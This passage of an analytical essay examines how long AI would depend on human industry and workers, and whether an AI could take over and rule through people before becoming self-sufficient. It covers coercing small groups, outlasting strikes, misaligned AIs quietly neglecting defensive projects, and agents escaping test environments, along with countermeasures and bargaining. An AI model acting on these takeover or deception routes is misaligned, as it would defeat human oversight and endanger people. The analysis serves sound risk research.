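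Real production would run into shortages first, most severely of the precision gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that current world supply could support about 500,000 humanoids a year if it all went to robots. They expect this limit to rise because gearboxes are much easier to make than chips. If robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Dexterous hands would make this harder, since the extra joints could triple the number of gearboxes each robot needs.

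These estimates assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots, which could speed up production later. The surge also depends on robots becoming truly useful, which Cotra and Lee disagree about.

### Tacit knowledge

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. He points to the thousands of people in Taiwan who know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. An AI that had read every textbook would still lack that knowledge.

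Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AIs on this knowledge by then, because automating the Taiwanese workers' jobs would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first reply depends on companies letting AIs watch or do the work while the experts are still there, but chip companies guard their methods closely. The second has the same weakness as the LessWrong reader's answer to Heninger, which is that learning by trial and error takes time and working machines. If AIs have run the factories for years before people disappear, Lee's thought experiment no longer applies, so the dispute is largely about how much people will have automated by then.

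### The incentive to automate chip factories

Collier suggested that chip factories have a much stronger reason to automate than a lunch-delivery company. Lee wasn't sure. Automation would save wages, but he doubted the factories would run much faster without people. He assumed that machines already do most of the routine work and that the remaining workers are there to fix them.

TSMC's wages are fairly small compared with its revenue. If each of its roughly 80,000 employees cost $100,000 a year, replacing all of them would save $8 billion a year, less than a tenth of the company's 2024 revenue of about $90 billion. Cotra argues instead that automation would let companies build more factories. AI developers want more chips than TSMC can make, and trained workers are scarce outside Taiwan. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but thought the main obstacle might be passing on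 the experts' knowledge rather than finding people to do the physical work.

Cotra seems right that the incentive is strong, given the shortage of AI chips and memory, but the task is still hard. Collier pointed out that the incentive is also weaker further up the supply chain, because a chip factory needs thousands of obscure parts and materials, few of which would justify their own automation project. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. She expects robots to learn many physical jobs together, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text.

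### The last few percent

Lee thinks companies will usually automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. A specialised robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and it can do nearly everything if someone brings it a box of parts. The company can then expand production without replacing that person, so Lee pays special attention to humanoids. If robotics advanced quickly but few companies bought humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential.

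The remaining tasks matter more to a self-sufficient AI than to a business, because one missing step can stop everything that depends on it. An online atlas by Globaia divides AI's physical supply chain into 109 stages. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. If each stage had a 99% chance of running without people, and the chances were independent, the chance that all 109 would run would be only about one in three. At 95% per stage, it would be about 0.4%.

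The stages wouldn't be independent. If the same general-purpose robots worked at most of them, the stages would tend to succeed or fail together. An AI could also replace some missing products or live off stockpiles for a while. But the calculation shows why an almost fully automated economy could still be far from self-sufficient.

### How many people AI still needs

Cotra proposes tracking how many people AI still needs. This would involve mapping the whole AI production stack, working out which jobs people do and which machines do, and asking how many people could die without affecting the AIs. She doesn't know the number, but guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. If her forecast is right, she would expect the number needed to fall over the next few years.

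Nobody seems to have done this yet. Globaia's atlas would be a useful start, but it counts stages, sites and dependencies, not workers. Existing employment figures don't answer the question either, because most of the roughly 400,000 people who work for American electricity companies serve customers other than data centres.

The answer would also depend on how long the AI has to sustain itself and how many copies of it are running, so a useful count would have to specify both. An AI would have trouble within weeks if nobody delivered fuel, but it might manage for years without the engineers who design new chips. A few thousand copies would need far less industry than hundreds of millions.

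Cotra is especially interested in how soon the number might fall to thousands or hundreds, because an AI might then need to win over or coerce only a small group. She asked Lee about a society in which robots did most of the physical work and a thousand unskilled people did the rest, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI could direct them. Lee thought AI might be able to run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but that it would need tens of millions of people. The work is too spread out for a small group. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its tasks, that person has to be in Chile.

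If the true number today is 30 million, it would have to halve about every eight months to fall to 1,000 in ten years. Cotra's forecast requires at least that pace on average, since a self-sufficient AI would need no people. But the number could stay high for years, then drop suddenly if a general-purpose robot worked well enough to replace people in many jobs at once.

Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which robots are common and AIs do most of the research, but people still do some tasks. It may then be unclear how many of those people are irreplaceable. The only complete test would be to remove everyone, so an AI might also have to rely on an estimate.

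### Borrowing human industry

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence could use human industry until it had built its own, an AI could become dangerous well before it was self-sufficient. One of their examples on the If Anyone Builds It website is an AI that uses existing robots to build more efficient robot factories.

An AI could use the mines, power stations and chip factories that already exist, and learning to run them would take far less time than building them did. But very few of these facilities work without people. An AI that took control of a robotic arm would still need someone to bring it parts and repair it, so an AI using human industry would mostly depend on human workers. Existing humanoid robots would be little help, because most of them entertain visitors or collect data.

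Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a similar progression, in which AIs first direct human labour, because this requires better AI but not better robots. Autonomous robot factories would follow once human labour limited growth, and nanotechnology would come after that. The paper is about how an economy might grow, not how an AI might seize power. But if the order is right, there would be a period in which AIs organised much of the world's work while people still did the physical work.

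An AI trying to become self-sufficient would have to get through this period without people cutting off its supplies. Cotra suggests watching for signs of such an attempt. She expects that if a current model tried to take over, it would take steps towards greater self-sufficiency, and people might notice them.

### Self-replicating micro-machines

All of this assumes that AIs would replace people with robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might skip that stage by developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She suggests AIs might eventually run inside machines similar to bacteria, which would replicate within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. If this were possible, an AI might not need human-like hands, precision gearboxes or today's chip factories.

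Bacteria show that something microscopic can copy itself from common materials, but not that anyone could design a microscopic machine that also runs an AI or does the work of an industry. Lee compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. He suspects that copying the abilities of living things could take a completely different kind of technology and decades of work, though he thinks enough intelligent AIs would probably find some solution eventually.

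Much of the disagreement is about how far thinking can replace experiments. AI's recent success at designing proteins makes Cotra's suggestion somewhat more plausible, but a protein that binds to its target is far simpler than a machine that builds copies of itself.

Neither Cotra nor Lee gives a probability for micro-machines alone. Cotra says it is hard to argue that the probability is very low, and Lee disagrees with her about how quickly a superintelligence could discover such a technology. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within twenty years, so his probability of its arriving through micro-machines in that time must also be below 10%, however confident he is that humanoid robots will be slow to arrive.

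## Whether an AI could rule while it still needs people

An AI may not need to be self-sufficient before it can take over, so Lee's forecast is not very reassuring. Dictators have always depended on farmers, engineers and soldiers who could bring them down by refusing to work, yet some have stayed in power for decades.

Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did key physical tasks. She warns against waiting until AIs are self-sufficient before putting safety measures in place. AIs might also become self-sufficient partly by deceiving or coercing people into building what they lack.

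### Dependence in both directions

People may come to depend on AIs even while AIs still need human help. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes Cotra's description of how this could lead to a takeover. An AI company hands over more and more of its work to agents, until a group of rogue agents controls the company and the development of later AIs. By then, governments and armed forces "may fully depend on these systems", which could let the agents seize military power.

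Steckler thinks seizing military power is much harder than such accounts suggest. He takes seriously the recent incidents in which agents escaped test environments and broke into companies, but doubts they are early signs of AIs overthrowing governments by force. He worries more about poorly controlled AI in the armed forces, because it could do great harm without a takeover. He argues that many remedies would reduce both dangers and that officials would accept them more readily if they didn't have to believe in a takeover first.

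Much of this disagreement is over the word "fully". An army that uses AI to analyse intelligence can still fight without it, though less well, but an army that can't move or communicate without AI has little means of resisting one. For takeover, automating armies and government offices may therefore matter more than automating mines and chip factories, and it requires far fewer robots.

### How many helpers, and how replaceable

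In a debate with Lee, Cotra warned that once AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could make a takeover possible.

If one person in a million were willing to knowingly help an AI take over, it would have about 8,200 recruits worldwide. That would be more than enough for an AI that needed 1,000 people, but far short of the tens of millions that Cotra guesses are necessary today. The recruits would also need the right skills and have to live in the right places.

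But an AI wouldn't need every worker to support it knowingly. Power station staff usually keep working through changes of government that many of them dislike, because they need their wages and their neighbours need electricity. If an AI took control without much visible disruption, most of the people it needed might carry on with their jobs. So needing millions of workers is a bigger problem for an AI that everyone recognises as an enemy than for one that rules quietly.

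The workers' skills matter as well as their number. An AI that needs 1,000 people to carry boxes can replace any of them within a day, so none of them has much bargaining power. They could each ask for a lot if they were the only 1,000 people who could repair a machine it needs. Cotra makes a similar distinction between AIs that need specialists and AIs that know enough to direct anybody. An AI that learned the specialists' work could weaken their position without building any robots.

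### What workers and states could withhold

In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with the help of mutinous troops, and Germany's elected government fled. Millions of workers went on strike, many civil servants refused to follow Kapp's orders, and he gave up after four days. His soldiers had taken the capital, but he couldn't govern without the cooperation of workers and civil servants. An AI that took over while it still needed tens of millions of people could have the same problem.

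The strength of such a refusal depends on how soon it would affect the AI and how much it would hurt everyone else. The table gives rough estimates, assuming that the AI runs in ordinary data centres and has no stockpiles.

| Who refuses to work | When the AI would feel it | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of the grid and power stations | Hours to days | Electricity, and soon running water |
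| Fuel suppliers | Days to weeks | Heating, transport and much of their electricity |
| Data-centre technicians | Days to months | Online services |
| Chip factories and their suppliers | Years | New electronics |

Power workers could act fastest, but households would probably lose electricity before a data centre with its own generators did. The countries that make chips and chip-making machines would harm their own people less by refusing to supply them, but the AI could keep running for years on the chips it already had. Technicians could damage the AI more while harming the public less, but there are relatively few of them, so they would be easier to win over or replace.

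A later strike shows how a ruler can outlast workers it depends on. In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers stopped work at the request of their government in exile. The German occupiers brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed most, and the strike lasted until the liberation in May 1945. Meanwhile, the western Netherlands ran short of food and fuel, and around 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. The occupiers weren't self-sufficient, but they could endure the strike for longer than Dutch civilians, who also relied on the trains.

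An AI with a small data centre, its own power supply and a store of spare parts might be in a similar position. It would only have to outlast the strike. People could therefore lose much of their leverage years before any AI met Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency.

Lee doubts that people would put up with a society in which an AI made all the decisions and directed them through earpieces, although he adds, "I hope they wouldn't." Some evidence supports him. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Mass refusal can defeat armed rulers, though it succeeded only about half the time.

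But those campaigns did much better when soldiers and police changed sides. An AI that relied on human soldiers would have the same weakness as other rulers, while one with enough armed machines might not. People may also be more willing to take orders from software than Lee expects. Many delivery drivers already get most of their instructions from an app, though they can quit and they know that people own the company.

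### Options against an AI that has spread

Governments could also attack the AI directly. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do about a hostile AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He chose three options that the country might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach.

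One option Vermeer assessed was to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage the electronics the AI depends on. Vermeer found the effect on the AI highly uncertain. The pulse would also do enormous damage to infrastructure, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate. Another option was to shut down the internet worldwide. This could make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate, but it would also disrupt essential services, and the shutdown probably wouldn't be complete.

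The last option was to release specialised AI tools that would remove the rogue AI from computers or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer thought these more likely to work than the other options, but they don't exist yet, and people might lose control of them too. He judged none of the options dependable and warned that even a combination might not be enough. He concluded that governments should plan and coordinate their responses before a crisis, and that preventing one is extremely important.

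These findings apply most directly to a late stage of AI development, because Vermeer assumes that the AI can already function without human maintainers. He also does not cover deterring or persuading the AI, or local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, though he thinks these are probably critical parts of an overall strategy. An AI that still needed people would be more vulnerable to these measures than the one he assumes.

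One of his conditions for a pulse attack, that it must hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to keep resisting, applies at any stage. As long as people and the AI share a grid, any measure drastic enough to stop the AI everywhere is likely to fail that test. The power workers face the same problem on a smaller scale.

Some people are more hopeful about defence. *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, cites another RAND paper that expects people to be able to "design practical safeguards" to protect American infrastructure from a superintelligence. The post points out that such safeguards would also help against a state, company or criminal using an obedient superintelligence, a problem that making AIs obedient wouldn't solve.

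### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

People can use their leverage only if they know what they are facing. RAND explored this problem in 2025 by running an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" four times with different groups. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each session took two hours.

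In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption nationwide. Nobody knew who was responsible, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They had not communicated with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

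The participants' advice depended above all on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible, because a country can hardly mobilise against China while asking it to cooperate closely.

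They also suggested steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down selectively. They expected to need help from the companies that make and run the systems, some of them foreign, and from AI developers, who employ most of the experts. They wanted a detailed plan, but said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

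Many participants in the exercise thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively if a rogue AI was behind the attack. That is weak evidence about what would happen, because Smith and colleagues had written a scenario in which the agents had already spread everywhere. The exercise is better evidence of how prepared officials are. Experienced people spent much of their time working out who the enemy was, which took a week in the scenario. The two RAND papers also aren't fully independent, since Vermeer worked on both.

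### Whether defences could keep up

In the scenario AI 2027, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and kills nearly everyone in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in a July 2025 essay that people could prepare well enough to change that outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's main authors, reposted the essay with replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025).

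Buterin mainly objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with better sensors and air filters.

For example, he guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, quickly telling people they are infected threefold, and modestly stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying these gives an 18-fold reduction, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading. The calculation assumes that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone has them.

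Buterin is also optimistic about computer security. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would discover many flaws, but developers with similar tools could find them before releasing their software. He wants people to protect themselves from manipulation with their own loyal AIs, which would warn them when something is trying to mislead them. In the short term, he thinks it might be enough for politicians, officials and other important decision-makers to have this protection.

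Buterin says three things must be true for any of this to work. Local authorities must run physical security, and one AI must not control them all. That AI must not be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking. It also must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, though he doesn't promise that people would win. In Carlsmith's terms, good defences would lower the AI's chance of success and make its aversion to failure count for more in its decision.

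Kokotajlo expects a real conflict to be messier than the one in AI 2027, and he agrees that slower progress would leave more time to build defences. He also accepts that a friendly AI of similar ability could help people block any particular method of attack, but he doubts that there would be one. He expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out, and thinks a six-month lead would probably be decisive. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another and at least one had a trustworthy AI.

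Kokotajlo's most important reply is that if the best AIs are all misaligned, people will be asking them to design defences against themselves. The AIs could appear to work on many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them.

Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, suggested that a company could ask human experts and its AI separately for the 50 most promising defensive projects, then treat any good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo thought people would disagree about what the omissions meant. He compared this to OpenAI's governance, where outsiders can easily list reforms the company hasn't made but can't agree on whether this proves bad intentions.

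Davidson also questioned whether a six-month lead would matter so much if it took years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. His point is weaker if the AI can rule through existing institutions than if it needs armies of robots. Defenders can use the time an AI needs to replace people only if they know about the threat.

Kokotajlo also distinguishes surviving an attack from defeating the attacker. France might protect its grid and networks perfectly and still lose to an AI that commanded huge robot forces built in the United States and China. But in that scenario the AI already controls the world's two largest economies, so the defenders have mostly lost before the fighting starts. Buterin's proposals would help more if people adopted them earlier, while governments and companies could still refuse to hand over that control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not read the essay, was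 sceptical that people would act early. He asked why, before AI-induced psychosis appeared, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of it.

### Bargaining with an AI

People might also offer an AI a share of power or resources for helping them against other AIs. Davidson thinks people have some advantages in making such deals. They can use courts and contracts, whereas an AI planning to break the law has a harder time convincing its partners that it will keep its word. A single AI that accepted an offer could also expose the others.

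Lukas Finnveden, another participant, favours trying this but doesn't expect it to prevent takeover reliably. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that people would offer AIs large shares of all future resources, even if doing so would work. Davidson replied that a small share might satisfy many AIs, and that a few people could make the offer without waiting for everyone to agree.

A third commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that no real deal is possible, because a superintelligence would betray people once they were "no longer useful". But as long as an AI relies on human workers, it has a practical reason to keep its promises, whatever its values. That reason weakens as machines take over the work, and eventually disappears. A deal made while the AI still needs people would therefore have to give them some lasting protection before they lost their leverage.

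### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, helped invent the standard method of training AI with human feedback. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that if development continues as fast as possible, the chance is "something like a coin flip". He hopes governments will lower that chance by slowing development.

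A week later, Patel (2026) published *Paul Christiano*, an interview in which Christiano, speaking for himself and not for the board, gave shorter-term figures. He put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers press ahead without precautions that slow them down. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

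These numbers are reasonably consistent. A 50% risk spread evenly over three years is about 21% a year, which fits "significantly" more than 10% in the first year, especially since Christiano thinks much of the risk comes later. But the numbers are one expert's judgements, and nobody can check them against past takeovers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his view partly because of the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Those results are strong evidence of reasoning ability but much weaker evidence about whether an AI could control a country.

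*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the route to takeover that Christiano considers plausible. Rogue agents gain control of the company that made them and copy themselves elsewhere. Billions of superhuman copies then take control of the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Billions looks high compared with Li and Bye's estimate for the best current models, though much more efficient AI could close the gap. Steckler doubts the last step, from controlling computers to controlling a government with an army.

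Christiano also wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. Otherwise, he argues, a company that slowed down for safety could lose its methods to a rival that didn't. According to Constantin, he admits that few people share this view. But it follows from Vermeer's conclusion about prevention, because pausing can't easily prevent a crisis if someone else can steal the work and continue.

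### Takeover in three years, self-sufficiency in fifty

Christiano and Lee are forecasting different events. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AIs "call the shots" on Earth as people do now, and that even the US president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. His definition doesn't require many people to die, though he thinks many could during or soon after the transition. It also doesn't require AIs to be able to mine ore or make chips without people. Someone could therefore consistently expect a takeover by 2029 and self-sufficient AI in the 2070s.

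Other forecasters also separate intellectual from physical progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he considers superhuman AI possible before 2029 but expects people to remain necessary for years.

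If both Christiano's fear and one of the slower forecasts came true, the AIs would have to rule through human workers until they became self-sufficient. Suppose they took over at the end of 2029. If they became self-sufficient in early 2036, the date by which Cotra thinks this more likely than not, they would depend on people for about six years. Lee's median of fifty years would mean about 46 years of dependence. If people had a 5% chance each year of overthrowing the AIs, the AIs would have about a 74% chance of lasting six years, but only a 9% chance of lasting 46.

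The 5% figure is invented, and the risk probably wouldn't stay constant. Rebellion might be most likely in the first months, before the AIs had secured their position, and less likely as a generation grew up under their rule. Lee's forecast is also for a world where companies buy robots when that is profitable. AIs in charge of the economy could put far more of its output into robots and chip factories, as governments have done with weapons in wartime. That could shorten the wait considerably, but people would have to do much of the building at first, and they could do it slowly or badly.
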